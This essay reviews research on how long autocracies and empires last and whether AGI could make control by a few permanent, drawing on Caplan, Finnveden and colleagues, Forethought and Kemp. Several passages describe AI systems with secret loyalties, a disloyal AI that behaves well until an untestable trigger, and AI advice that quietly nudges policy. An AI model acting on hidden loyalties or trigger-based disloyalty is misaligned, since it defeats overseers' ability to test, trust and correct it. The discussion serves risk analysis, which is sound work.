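Dictators were easier to remove than the regimes they led. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, but the same group stayed in power about half the time, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. When a regime fell, another autocracy replaced it more often than a democracy did. The median unbroken period of undemocratic rule was 23 or 28 years, depending on which of two common measures is used, compared with 14 years for a single regime.

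Older records also show systems of rule outlasting individual rulers. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 and found that reigns ended at a constant rate, with half over within ten years. Imperial rule still lasted, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, yet the west had emperors for about five centuries.

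The wait for democracy may be longer still where autocracy is most complete. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* scores regimes from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), estimates the odds of moving between scores from past changes, and simulates 100,000 regimes that start at −10. Half of them take more than about 69 years to become democracies, but the times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 62 years. The model assumes that a regime's next move depends only on its present score, so it doesn't account for factors such as twenty years of practice at suppressing opponents.

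How a regime falls is related to what comes next. Geddes and colleagues found that democracy followed fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders, but nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or a change of rules by insiders. They caution that other differences between the countries might explain part of this gap.

Personal dictators have the most to fear from giving up power. After losing it, 69% of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in regimes run by a dominant party. Force of some kind brought down more than 80% of personal dictatorships. So one-man rule tends to be reversed fairly soon, but usually by force, and another autocrat often takes over.

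### Do states weaken with age?

If every regime became more fragile as it aged, without limit, no control could be permanent. To test whether regimes become more fragile with age, researchers have used survival analysis, which doctors use to study how the risk of death changes as people get older.

Arbesman (2011) collected the lifetimes of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifetimes fitted a pattern in which an empire's yearly risk of ending does not change with age. That risk is about 0.45%, which would give an empire roughly a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

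A larger study in 2023, by Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues, found a different effect of age. They compiled data on 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and checked the results against 291 political units from a separate historical database. In both datasets, the risk of ending rose for about the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The rise remained when they left out dynasties, which often end simply because a family runs out of heirs or quarrels over the succession. Kemp explains the findings in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025).

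According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100. The risk for states levels off, so a few can last much longer than the rest, and the study gives no maximum age for states. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that it is unclear whether present-day states follow this pattern, since modern technology and economic cooperation may stabilise them.

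The data also include some endings that freed nobody. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an "end" can mean a complete collapse, a coup that changed the dynasty, or a fundamental change of political form. His example of the last is Rome's change from a republic to an empire, which concentrated control further. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, describes a stricter version of the data that counts only the loss of independence for more than 25 years. Even that version measures who governs a territory, and a conquered people may find the new rulers just as hard to remove.

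Why might states weaken? Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose that the burden of running an empire grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. If *x* is an empire's territory and *t* is the time in years from its peak, their equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *r* *x* (1 − e^(*αt*))

Here *r* sets the speed of expansion and *α* is the rate at which the burden grows. Before the peak, *t* is negative, so the bracket is positive and the empire expands. After the peak, the bracket is negative and the empire shrinks faster and faster relative to its size. Roman and colleagues fitted this curve to 14 empires. For Britain, the best fit has the burden growing by about 7% a year. They compare this with the Colonial Service, which grew by 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts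 in 1954.

The fit is weak evidence that decline is inevitable, because all 14 empires had already declined and the equation can only produce empires that decline. Roman and colleagues also treat some abrupt losses as quirks of record-keeping and smooth them out. One of these is the loss of 90% of Portugal's empire between 1820 and 1822, even though Brazil did declare independence in 1822. For Nazi Germany, which is also among the 14, the equation has no term for the Allied armies, and the burden is the square root of the country's economic output, which grew by about 3% a year.

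### Does everything end?

Every past regime ended, but this is partly true by definition, because a regime that hasn't ended is not yet past. The Kim family, for example, has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice. To estimate how long regimes last, we also need to include the ones that still exist, and we don't know when those will end.

A more serious problem is that all the regimes in the record faced similar dangers. None of them ruled the whole world, so each had foreign rivals or might acquire some. In modern weapons, the American nuclear monopoly came closest to being an exception, but it ended after four years when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Every regime also needed human soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey.

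Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, so that half of such regimes fall within about 14 years, as in the data on modern autocracies, and that four of those five percentage points come from foreign rivals and disobedient helpers. A regime that eliminated both dangers would have a 1% chance of falling each year and a median life of 69 years. If it then cut the remaining risk to 0.01%, perhaps by solving the problem of succession, the median would be about 6,900 years. We could learn almost nothing about such a regime from the historical average, because the causes behind that average would be gone.

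Rival powers have become fewer over the long run. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimates that over 5,000 years the effective number of political units has fallen from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. These averages give more weight to large units, so they are much lower than the number of countries. If the trend continued, only one unit would eventually remain. But 5,000 years of conquest may be a poor guide to the next century, and the number of independent countries has grown greatly since 1945.

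*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* offers some reason to doubt that a world state without rivals would last. In its simulation of farming states, 30% collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires have few neighbours strong enough to invade them, and all of them collapse from within. These collapses happen because the model assumes that populations grow until there are too few elite positions for the people who want them, and that the state then breaks down. The result would apply to a modern world state only if it had a similar problem.

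Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a partial test of whether concentrated power lasts when no foreign rival threatens it. From the 1630s the shoguns kept almost all foreigners out, and for two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened them. Their rule lasted 265 years, which is long but not extraordinary. It ended in 1868, 15 years after American warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. The arrival weakened the shogunate, but Japanese lords overthrew it with their own armies, which the shoguns had never eliminated.

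## Could new technology make control by a few permanent?

The regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao all fell or softened within a few decades. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inevitable or lucky. If totalitarianism could never last, he wrote, it probably wouldn't count as a global catastrophic risk. But if these regimes were brief only by accident, and future totalitarians could learn from them how to stay in power, totalitarianism would be one of the most important risks to prevent.

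Caplan thought succession was the weak point of total rule. A dictator can hold his system together while he lives, but his successor may believe in it less, particularly after seeing how people live elsewhere. Caplan argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A regime could shield its future leaders from such examples, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals.

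A regime could escape this dilemma if its leader never needed a successor, or if it had no rivals. Caplan therefore warned against any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and against any movement towards world government. Herb Kahler, a reader of his post, objected that a world government would have no foreign enemy, and that despots need one as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers. This is a fair point about how such a regime might begin, but it is less reassuring about one that already exists, since Stalin found many enemies at home to use as an excuse.

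Caplan expected countries to unite because they feared some shared danger. *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers another route, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might itself become a world government. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Forethought tentatively concludes that a government should lead the project, because company boards were not designed or tested for governing political power. A company's AGI would by default serve either the company's chief executive or its governance structure, and the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

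### Leaders who don't age and helpers who don't disobey

A treatment that stopped people ageing would be the most direct solution to the problem of succession. Better lie detectors might also help, as Clare points out, because a regime could use them to avoid hiring anyone who wasn't a true believer. A dying dictator could use one to choose his heir. Other technologies, such as mobile phones and encrypted messages, make it easier to organise against a regime.

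*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. That is less than Caplan's emphasis on succession might suggest, but most dictators lose power long before they grow old. The average could also hide a few very long reigns, which are the kind Caplan worries about. If one dictator in 20 ruled for an extra 80 years and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years.

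Even a ruler who never died would need people to carry out his orders. A general who is good at winning wars is also good at staging coups, so dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to capable ones, and have governed badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes two ways AI might free them from this trade-off. AI could watch subordinates more closely, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending without relying on informants who have interests of their own. Or it could replace the subordinates.

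Gunitsky is sceptical. He retells a fable by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem about a robot king who has his ministers and family killed, then has himself extended into every corner of his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When the king falls asleep, his own dreams plot against him. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also reject the common view that AI is a sure solution to authoritarians' problems.

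Replacing officials with machines helps a ruler only if the machines are loyal to him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that the head of an institution could make its whole AI workforce loyal to himself alone, but also that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler who relied on such systems would have replaced officials he could at least interrogate with machines that secretly served the engineer who built them.

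### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that control could become permanent. It defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, which covers more than seizures of power. For example, if independent groups left Earth in different directions to settle space, coordinating them all might become permanently impossible.

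Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned about lock-in of values. This happens when powerful people or systems could still adopt many different values before a certain time, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. They count this as lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years, even if it eventually ends.

Ord defines lock-in differently. In *The precipice*, it happens when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. It isn't clear whether this covers a ruler who hands over power to machines he has built to avoid change, since the machines could make changes but never will. Finnveden and colleagues get around this problem by asking only how likely change is. But they admit that their definition treats a society that has rashly fixed its first idea of how people should live the same as one that has thought for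 so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, although it is still willing to.

Lock-in can also be good. People might want to lock in basic human rights, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or even the right to vote on everything else.

### How an institution might last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that, once AGI exists, people could build an institution that would pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They assume AI of roughly human ability, because they think the argument needs nothing more capable.

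To pursue the same values for that long, an institution would first have to remember them. Writing is a poor way to preserve values because it can't answer new questions. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it what they think about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, such as digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could start up one of these minds and ask it.

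Stored minds would be useless if they decayed, but computers can correct errors by keeping several copies of the same information and using the value that most of them share. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in two billion with 11. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteorite that hit the computer would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would also need to keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost.

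An institution also needs workers who act on its values, but human workers always have other desires, such as status and survival. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems could eventually be more dependable, because engineers could give them a single goal, test them in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps read their thoughts. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. But Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. It could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could study them for as long as it liked.

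Loyal AI systems might not stay loyal. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but an AI system also has to learn about the world, which might change its values. People's values seem to be stored in a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and the same may be true of AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to an earlier state that it had already tested, or have older systems that had learned less supervise newer ones. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts, and have them vote.

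A disloyal system might still pass every test. It could behave well until it received a signal that it could recognise but its testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a particular very large number. Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping systems under supervision whenever they receive an input that nobody could have tested, and examining their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. If these systems could suffer, treating them this way might be a moral catastrophe, but unscrupulous founders could do it anyway.

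Natural disasters would probably not end such an institution. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural risks this century at about one in 10,000, and machines would be better able to survive natural disasters than people are. They can't catch biological diseases. Asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions are global dangers mainly because the dust can block the sun for years, which would kill crops but would not stop machines that ran on nuclear power or stored fuel. Life as complex as ours will probably become impossible on Earth in one to two billion years as the sun changes, so the institution would have to move into space to last longer.

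The institution would also have to suppress its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so they only need to show that it could keep that dominance. Its machines would do all the essential work, so a general strike would not hurt it. It would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling an institution of similar strength, or escaping into space and returning with an army. It probably wouldn't need to censor ideas, since people who might believe them would have no way to threaten it.

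At the extreme, the institution could assign one AI guard to watch each person all the time. By one rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, guards for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world economy produces. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold every decade. Even at the slower rate, the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion in 20 years, and they expect AI to make the world much richer in the meantime. They also think a dominant institution could manage with far less surveillance.

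They make three exceptions. The institution might meet aliens stronger than itself, although the models they cite suggest this is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out. Some unknown physical event might also disrupt the whole universe.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage, disasters and rivals solid, but are less sure about AI systems that stay loyal. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, though they say they can't identify every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by preventing all change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

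### Where the argument could fail

Perhaps nobody will solve the alignment problem. In that case a ruler could not safely delegate his power to machines, and his regime would have the same weaknesses as earlier ones. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people kept building more capable AI anyway, the likely result would be rule by AI systems that nobody controls. They concede, though, that permanent control by a few *people* depends on solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done yet.

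Drift is harder to rule out than Finnveden and colleagues sometimes suggest. A vote among many copies of a mind protects against random changes, just as storing 11 copies of a digit is safer than storing one, but it doesn't protect against changes that affect every copy alike. If a new argument would persuade the original mind, it would probably persuade most of its copies too, and the vote would confirm the change. The institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, and Finnveden and colleagues say that in an extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether. That would be very dangerous for a country with rivals, but less so for a world government, which would have none. Even so, the halt might leave the institution unable to deal with a threat its founders had not foreseen, or to leave Earth when it needed to.

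Values might also converge. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, institutions with very different founders might end up behaving similarly. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then be false for any institution that was serious about philosophy. It would still be true of institutions that refused to investigate certain questions, which a tyrant has obvious reasons to do.

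Some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, though Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would choose to pursue a goal forever if they couldn't revise it later. But a ruler wouldn't have to choose permanent control all at once. He might first secure his position for a few decades, and then find it fairly easy to secure it for a few centuries. Fast technological change could also push him towards permanent control. If AI made wars and upheavals ten times as frequent, a ruler who hoped to keep power for 40 years would have to survive as many of them as used to occur in 400. He might therefore need an extremely stable regime just to stay in power for life.

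The argument has a serious gap as a prediction, because it assumes that somebody has already won. Rivals might combine against anyone who came close to dominance, as they did against Hitler. Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement between powerful groups is a much bigger obstacle than the cost. They suggest AI might make agreement easier, since rivals who distrusted each other could jointly build a system to enforce a compromise and give it an army. But a compromise that satisfied most of the world's powers would have to reflect many people's interests, so it is less likely to leave a few in control. The more worrying case is a single group that gets so far ahead that the others have no time to combine.

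Once an institution was dominant, its critics would have fewer ways to bring it down. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity. If everything depended on one institution's computers, a single attack might do damage that it could not do in a more divided world.

### Getting in and getting out

Lasting regimes can take up most of the future even if they rarely begin. A simple two-state model shows why. In any year, a lasting regime either rules the world or does not. If there is none, one begins with probability *e* (for entry), and if there is one, it ends with probability *x* (for exit).

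Let *p* be the share of all years, over a very long time, in which such a regime is in power. Entries can happen only in the other years, so they occur at an average rate of (1 − *p*) × *e*. Exits occur at a rate of *p* × *x*. In the long run there must be about as many entries as exits, so these are equal, and

*p* = *e* / (*e* + *x*)

In the table, the world starts without such a regime and has a 0.1% chance of entering one in each year it is free. The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true rates.

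| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Average length of a regime | Chance that one is in power after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 9% | 61% | 91% |
| 0 | for ever | 10% | 63% | 100% |

How long the regimes last makes little difference in the first century, because in most cases none has begun, but it makes an enormous difference after 1,000 years. People living in that first century would have almost no evidence about which row of the table described their world.

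The formula depends only on the ratio of *e* to *x*, so halving the entry chance has the same effect on the long-run share as doubling the exit chance. Exit matters more in practice because technology might change it much more. The chance of exit is 200 times lower in the third row than in the first. To bring the regime's share of time back down to 5%, people would also have to make entry 200 times rarer, or about once in 200,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of preventing entry that reliably.

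If control by a few can never be reversed once established, any constant yearly chance of it arising, however small, means it will eventually happen. Reducing that chance to a lower constant only delays it. Finnveden and colleagues similarly say that a fixed yearly chance of entering some stable state is a solid reason to expect that society will end up in one. To avoid this indefinitely, the chance must keep falling quickly enough, just as humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk of extinction keeps falling. One way to achieve this might be to lock in something better first, which is why Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out for good.

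The model gives a regime the same chance of ending every year, but a ruler who kept improving his defences would become harder to remove over time. It also assumes that the world returns to its earlier condition when a regime ends, which may not happen. Ord, whom Clare quotes, says that a regime is only a dark age if it leaves all our options open once it ends, but an existential catastrophe if it leaves humanity more likely to collapse than to recover, even if it doesn't last for millions of years.

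### How likely is it?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. He repeated the estimate in a 2008 Econlib post, where he said that it involved guesswork and that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a world totalitarian government arises in the next 1,000 years. For Caplan's estimate to be right, that government would need a 10% chance of lasting another 1,000 years, which means a yearly chance of falling of about 0.23%. The typical autocracy since 1946 has had a yearly chance of about 5%, and at that rate the chance of lasting 1,000 years is practically zero. So the estimate is reasonable only if a world regime would be at least 20 times as durable as an ordinary one. Caplan thinks it might be, because it would have no foreign rivals and might have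 solved the problem of succession, though neither reason has been tested.

Clare considers the risk much lower than 5%, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarianism won't be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts 1,000 years, which could still end eventually. They may therefore disagree partly because they are estimating different things.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter, gives a much higher estimate, about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably follow the intentions of whoever controls them. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions held, these cases would add about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The estimate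 excludes worlds in which alignment fails and AI systems take control for themselves.

According to the post, the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Splitting a guess into smaller ones can show which possibilities worry someone most, but it adds no evidence about the total.

We can't treat the 23% as an update of Caplan's 5%, because they measure different things. If twenty people controlled the future but let everyone else live freely, there would be no totalitarian government. But a totalitarian party might rule the world through a committee of 200, which would count for Caplan but not for nonplus. Caplan also allowed 1,000 years for the regime to appear, whereas nonplus assumed that superintelligence will arrive this century.

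Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

If this breakdown is roughly right, it complicates Forethought's preference for a government-led AGI project. Such a project would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power alone, but it would also bring the head of government and the engineers together from the start. An alliance between them is one of the two routes that worry nonplus most.

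## How could concentrated control endanger survival as well as freedom?

Rule by a few people over everyone else would be unjust even if it kept everyone safe. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives this objection a fair amount of weight. Whether such rule would also make human extinction more likely is a separate question, and past atrocities don't settle it. A ruler's failings threaten human survival only if their effects can reach everyone. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 without endangering the species.

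Concentrated control might endanger survival in four ways. The ruler may not learn of a disaster in time, may be a dangerous person, or may make a single mistake that takes effect everywhere. The struggle to become ruler may also cause a catastrophe.

### When bad news doesn't reach the top

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 15 million and 45 million people, in peacetime. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, in which he forced peasants into communes and sent many of them to make steel. Local officials competed to please their superiors by reporting impossible harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later cut the figure to 200 million. In 1959 it took nearly 40% of a much smaller crop and exported about four million tonnes. In his history *Tombstone*, the journalist Yang Jisheng describes how officials in Xinyang, where about a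 million people died, held back 12,000 letters asking for help.

The economists Meng, Qian and Yared found in 2015 that, during China's Great Famine, death rates were higher in rural areas that produced *more* grain per person. They blame rigid grain quotas. The state decided in advance how much each area should hand over, demanded the largest share from the most productive areas, and did not adjust the quotas when harvests fell short.

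Mao saw some reports of widespread hunger in the spring of 1959, and that July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to him. Mao circulated the letter at a party meeting, dismissed Peng and began a purge of other doubters. The worst year of the famine came afterwards. Better reporting would have solved only part of the problem, because Mao could punish people for telling him the truth.

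A similar failure lasted for decades in Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and promised quick improvements in crops through treatments such as chilling the seeds. Stalin backed him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. Soviet universities stopped teaching genetics after 1948. Khrushchev also liked Lysenko, who kept his influence until 1965. During the Great Leap, Chinese officials took up Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species don't compete. They told peasants to sow seeds very close together, and many of the crowded seedlings died.

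Soviet party ideologists planned a conference in 1949 to attack physics in the same way, but the authorities cancelled it. According to a well-known story, which may not be true, the scientists working on the atom bomb warned that they could not build it without relativity and quantum mechanics. If the story is true, Stalin tolerated the truth in a subject where a foreign rival would have exploited an error. A world ruler would have no foreign rivals, and so would lack this reason to tolerate the truth.

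In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers tell the government what is happening, and elections give it a reason to act. By contrast, he said, the authorities during China's famine believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

Critics have looked for exceptions to Sen's claim. In 2009, the political scientist Olivier Rubin discussed Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Whether they refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial" and how democratic the country has to be. None was close in scale to the Chinese famine. Sen himself pointed out a more serious limitation. With Jean Drèze, he calculated that India's ordinary hunger and poor health care caused more extra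 deaths every eight years than China's famine had in total. Malnutrition that continues year after year doesn't make headlines the way a sudden famine does. So his argument gives some reason to expect open societies to respond well to visible disasters, but much less reason to expect them to notice a danger that builds up slowly or gives no warning.

### Who reaches the top, and what power does to them

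Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that cruel and manipulative people are unusually likely to gain power, partly because they want it more. They focus on four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such traits, and that leaders like them would endanger humanity's survival as well as their own subjects. People with these traits tend to take extreme risks and make threats more readily. Such a person might ignore warning signs while running an advanced AI project, or escalate an international crisis when others would stop to think.

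Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to these wider dangers is fairly weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. Political instability or extreme ideology might explain the atrocities better than malevolence does. Psychologists also know most about the psychopaths who end up in prison, who are probably less clever than those able to run a country.

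Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, told the German newspaper taz (*Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*) that about 1% of people meet the clinical criteria for psychopathy, compared with 3% to 21% in parliaments and boardrooms. If that range also applied to rulers, and each new ruler were an independent draw, the chance of at least one psychopath among ten successive rulers would be between 26% and 91%. These odds are too uncertain to support a forecast, but even a 26% chance is uncomfortable if each ruler can destroy the world.

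Sharing power should reduce the risk. If one in ten people at the top is dangerous, a committee of seven has only about a 0.3% chance of a dangerous majority, compared with 10% for a single ruler. This again assumes that the members are chosen independently of one another, which may not stay true. Stalin began as one member of a collective leadership and then replaced the others with his own supporters.

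The character of a ruler seems to matter more when fewer people can refuse him. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Since the timing of such deaths is largely chance, a change in the economy afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found that growth changed markedly, for better or worse, after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no such effect for democratic leaders.

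Power might also make ordinary people behave worse. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested this in 2015 by letting volunteers divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose to earn more by leaving the group as a whole with less, and they did so more often when they had more followers and more freedom in how to split the money. Honest people started out less corrupt, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. A more encouraging 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to them, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

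Experiments like these involve small sums and short periods, so they are weak evidence of what twenty years of absolute power does to someone. The argument in 80,000 Hours is about incentives, and it applies even if power doesn't change a ruler's character. Once his position is secure, he has no incentive to keep looking after other people, however good his intentions were at the start, because nothing happens to him if he stops.

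### One mistake that applies everywhere

Concentrating control can make extinction more likely even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Suppose humanity is divided equally among 20 countries, and each has a 5% chance of adopting a policy that kills everyone living under it. If the countries choose independently, one will be lost on average, and the chance of losing all 20 is practically zero. If one ruler with the same 5% chance of choosing such a policy decides for all of them, the average loss is still a twentieth of humanity, but the chance that everyone dies rises to 5%.

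The calculation assumes that countries make different mistakes and that the effects stay within their borders. If each country could release a pathogen that would kill everyone on Earth, having more decision-makers would make extinction *more* likely.

Countries that do things differently can also help after a mistake. The Great Leap Forward's policies applied to over a fifth of the world's population and caused a famine, but in 1961 China began to buy millions of tonnes of grain from countries such as Canada and Australia. Lysenko's control of Soviet biology didn't destroy genetics, because foreign scientists kept working on it and Soviet biologists could later learn from them. A world government that made either mistake would have no other country to buy from or learn from.

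A single ruler could deliberately keep some variety by letting provinces farm in different ways or paying scientists to challenge official theories. This would reduce the danger only if he let them continue after he became convinced they were wrong.

Moral mistakes could become permanent in the same way. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Such mistakes need not endanger survival, since a world that kept Roman slavery forever might still last a very long time.

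### The danger of the contest

A government that fears a rival could gain permanent control over it may have reason to start a war it would probably lose. Suppose it sees a 70% chance of this happening if it waits, which leaves a 30% chance of staying independent, and thinks attacking now would raise that chance to 40%. It might then attack, even if the war could kill far more people than the rival ever would. If it expected the rival's lead to last only ten years, waiting would look much better. The belief that control can't be reversed is therefore dangerous even if it is false.

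Governments have reasoned this way before. In 1914 some German generals wanted war soon because they expected Russia's army to be too strong by 1917, although historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision to fight.

Rivals can also endanger everyone by neglecting safety, even if they never fight. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger rises with the teams' hostility towards one another, because a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept a greater risk of disaster to prevent it. The danger also rises when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to take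 fewer precautions.

In one article, 80,000 Hours warns that even efforts to prevent a seizure of power could set off a scramble for it, since people who think everyone else is plotting may decide to move first. But control could also become concentrated without a dangerous contest. The article includes an invented scenario in which the executives of an AI company gain control over American policy by 2035, without violence, through thousands of small nudges in the advice their systems give.

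### Luke Kemp's argument that domination makes societies fragile

Kemp (2025) also makes a broader argument in *Goliath's Curse*, that fragility comes from domination itself, whoever is in charge. He replaces the word "civilisation" with "Goliath", meaning a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He says Goliaths contain the seeds of their own destruction.

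*The people's history of collapse*, a sympathetic blog post about Kemp's book, uses a fishing village to explain how a Goliath begins. One family finds the best fishing spot and smokes its catch to preserve it. The family can then hold feasts, lend food in bad times and eventually pay armed guards. The other villagers can't easily leave, because they depend on the same waters. Kemp thinks the rise of a Goliath requires resources that people can see, steal and store, weapons that a few can monopolise, and land that is hard to leave.

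As a Goliath grows richer, its elites compete for status and take over the state for their own benefit. In his Irish Times review of *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Andrew Lynch explains that once people stop believing they are all in it together, they can't unite against a drought, an epidemic or an invasion they might otherwise have survived. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Kemp on the 2023 study of how states age, similarly says in a Washington State University article that such shocks are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

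In Kemp's data on more than 300 states, the average lifetime was 326 years, but empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. He also uses archaeological evidence from Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, where a priestly ruling class held human sacrifices. The population halved within fifty years of the first signs of instability, and people later abandoned the whole area. According to *The people's history of collapse*, more equal early settlements tended to last longer than unequal ones, and Chinese emperors who took less from their subjects stayed in power longer. After the Bronze Age collapses, many people became taller and healthier.

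These findings fit the argument but don't prove it. *The vulnerability of aging states*, the 2023 study, leaves open why states become more fragile as they age. Large empires differ from small states in more than inequality, since they also have longer borders to defend and more conquered peoples who might rebel. Light taxes may not be what kept Chinese emperors in power, because peace and good harvests could have both allowed light taxes and made rebellion less likely.

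Another review, Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), says Kemp is aware that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. This makes it hard to say how most of them lived, although skeletons provide some evidence.

Reviewers have argued more about Kemp's remedies, which include citizens' assemblies and higher taxes on wealth. Lynch finds them too vague, and the book occasionally "a little too sure of itself". In Resilience's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), sustainability researcher Ted Trainer accepts most of Kemp's diagnosis but calls his view of the state debatable and his solutions naive, because Kemp doesn't explain how anyone could introduce them in a society that its elites already control. Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare* defends Kemp against the charge of offering easy answers, since he calls taking power from demagogues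 a "Herculean task".

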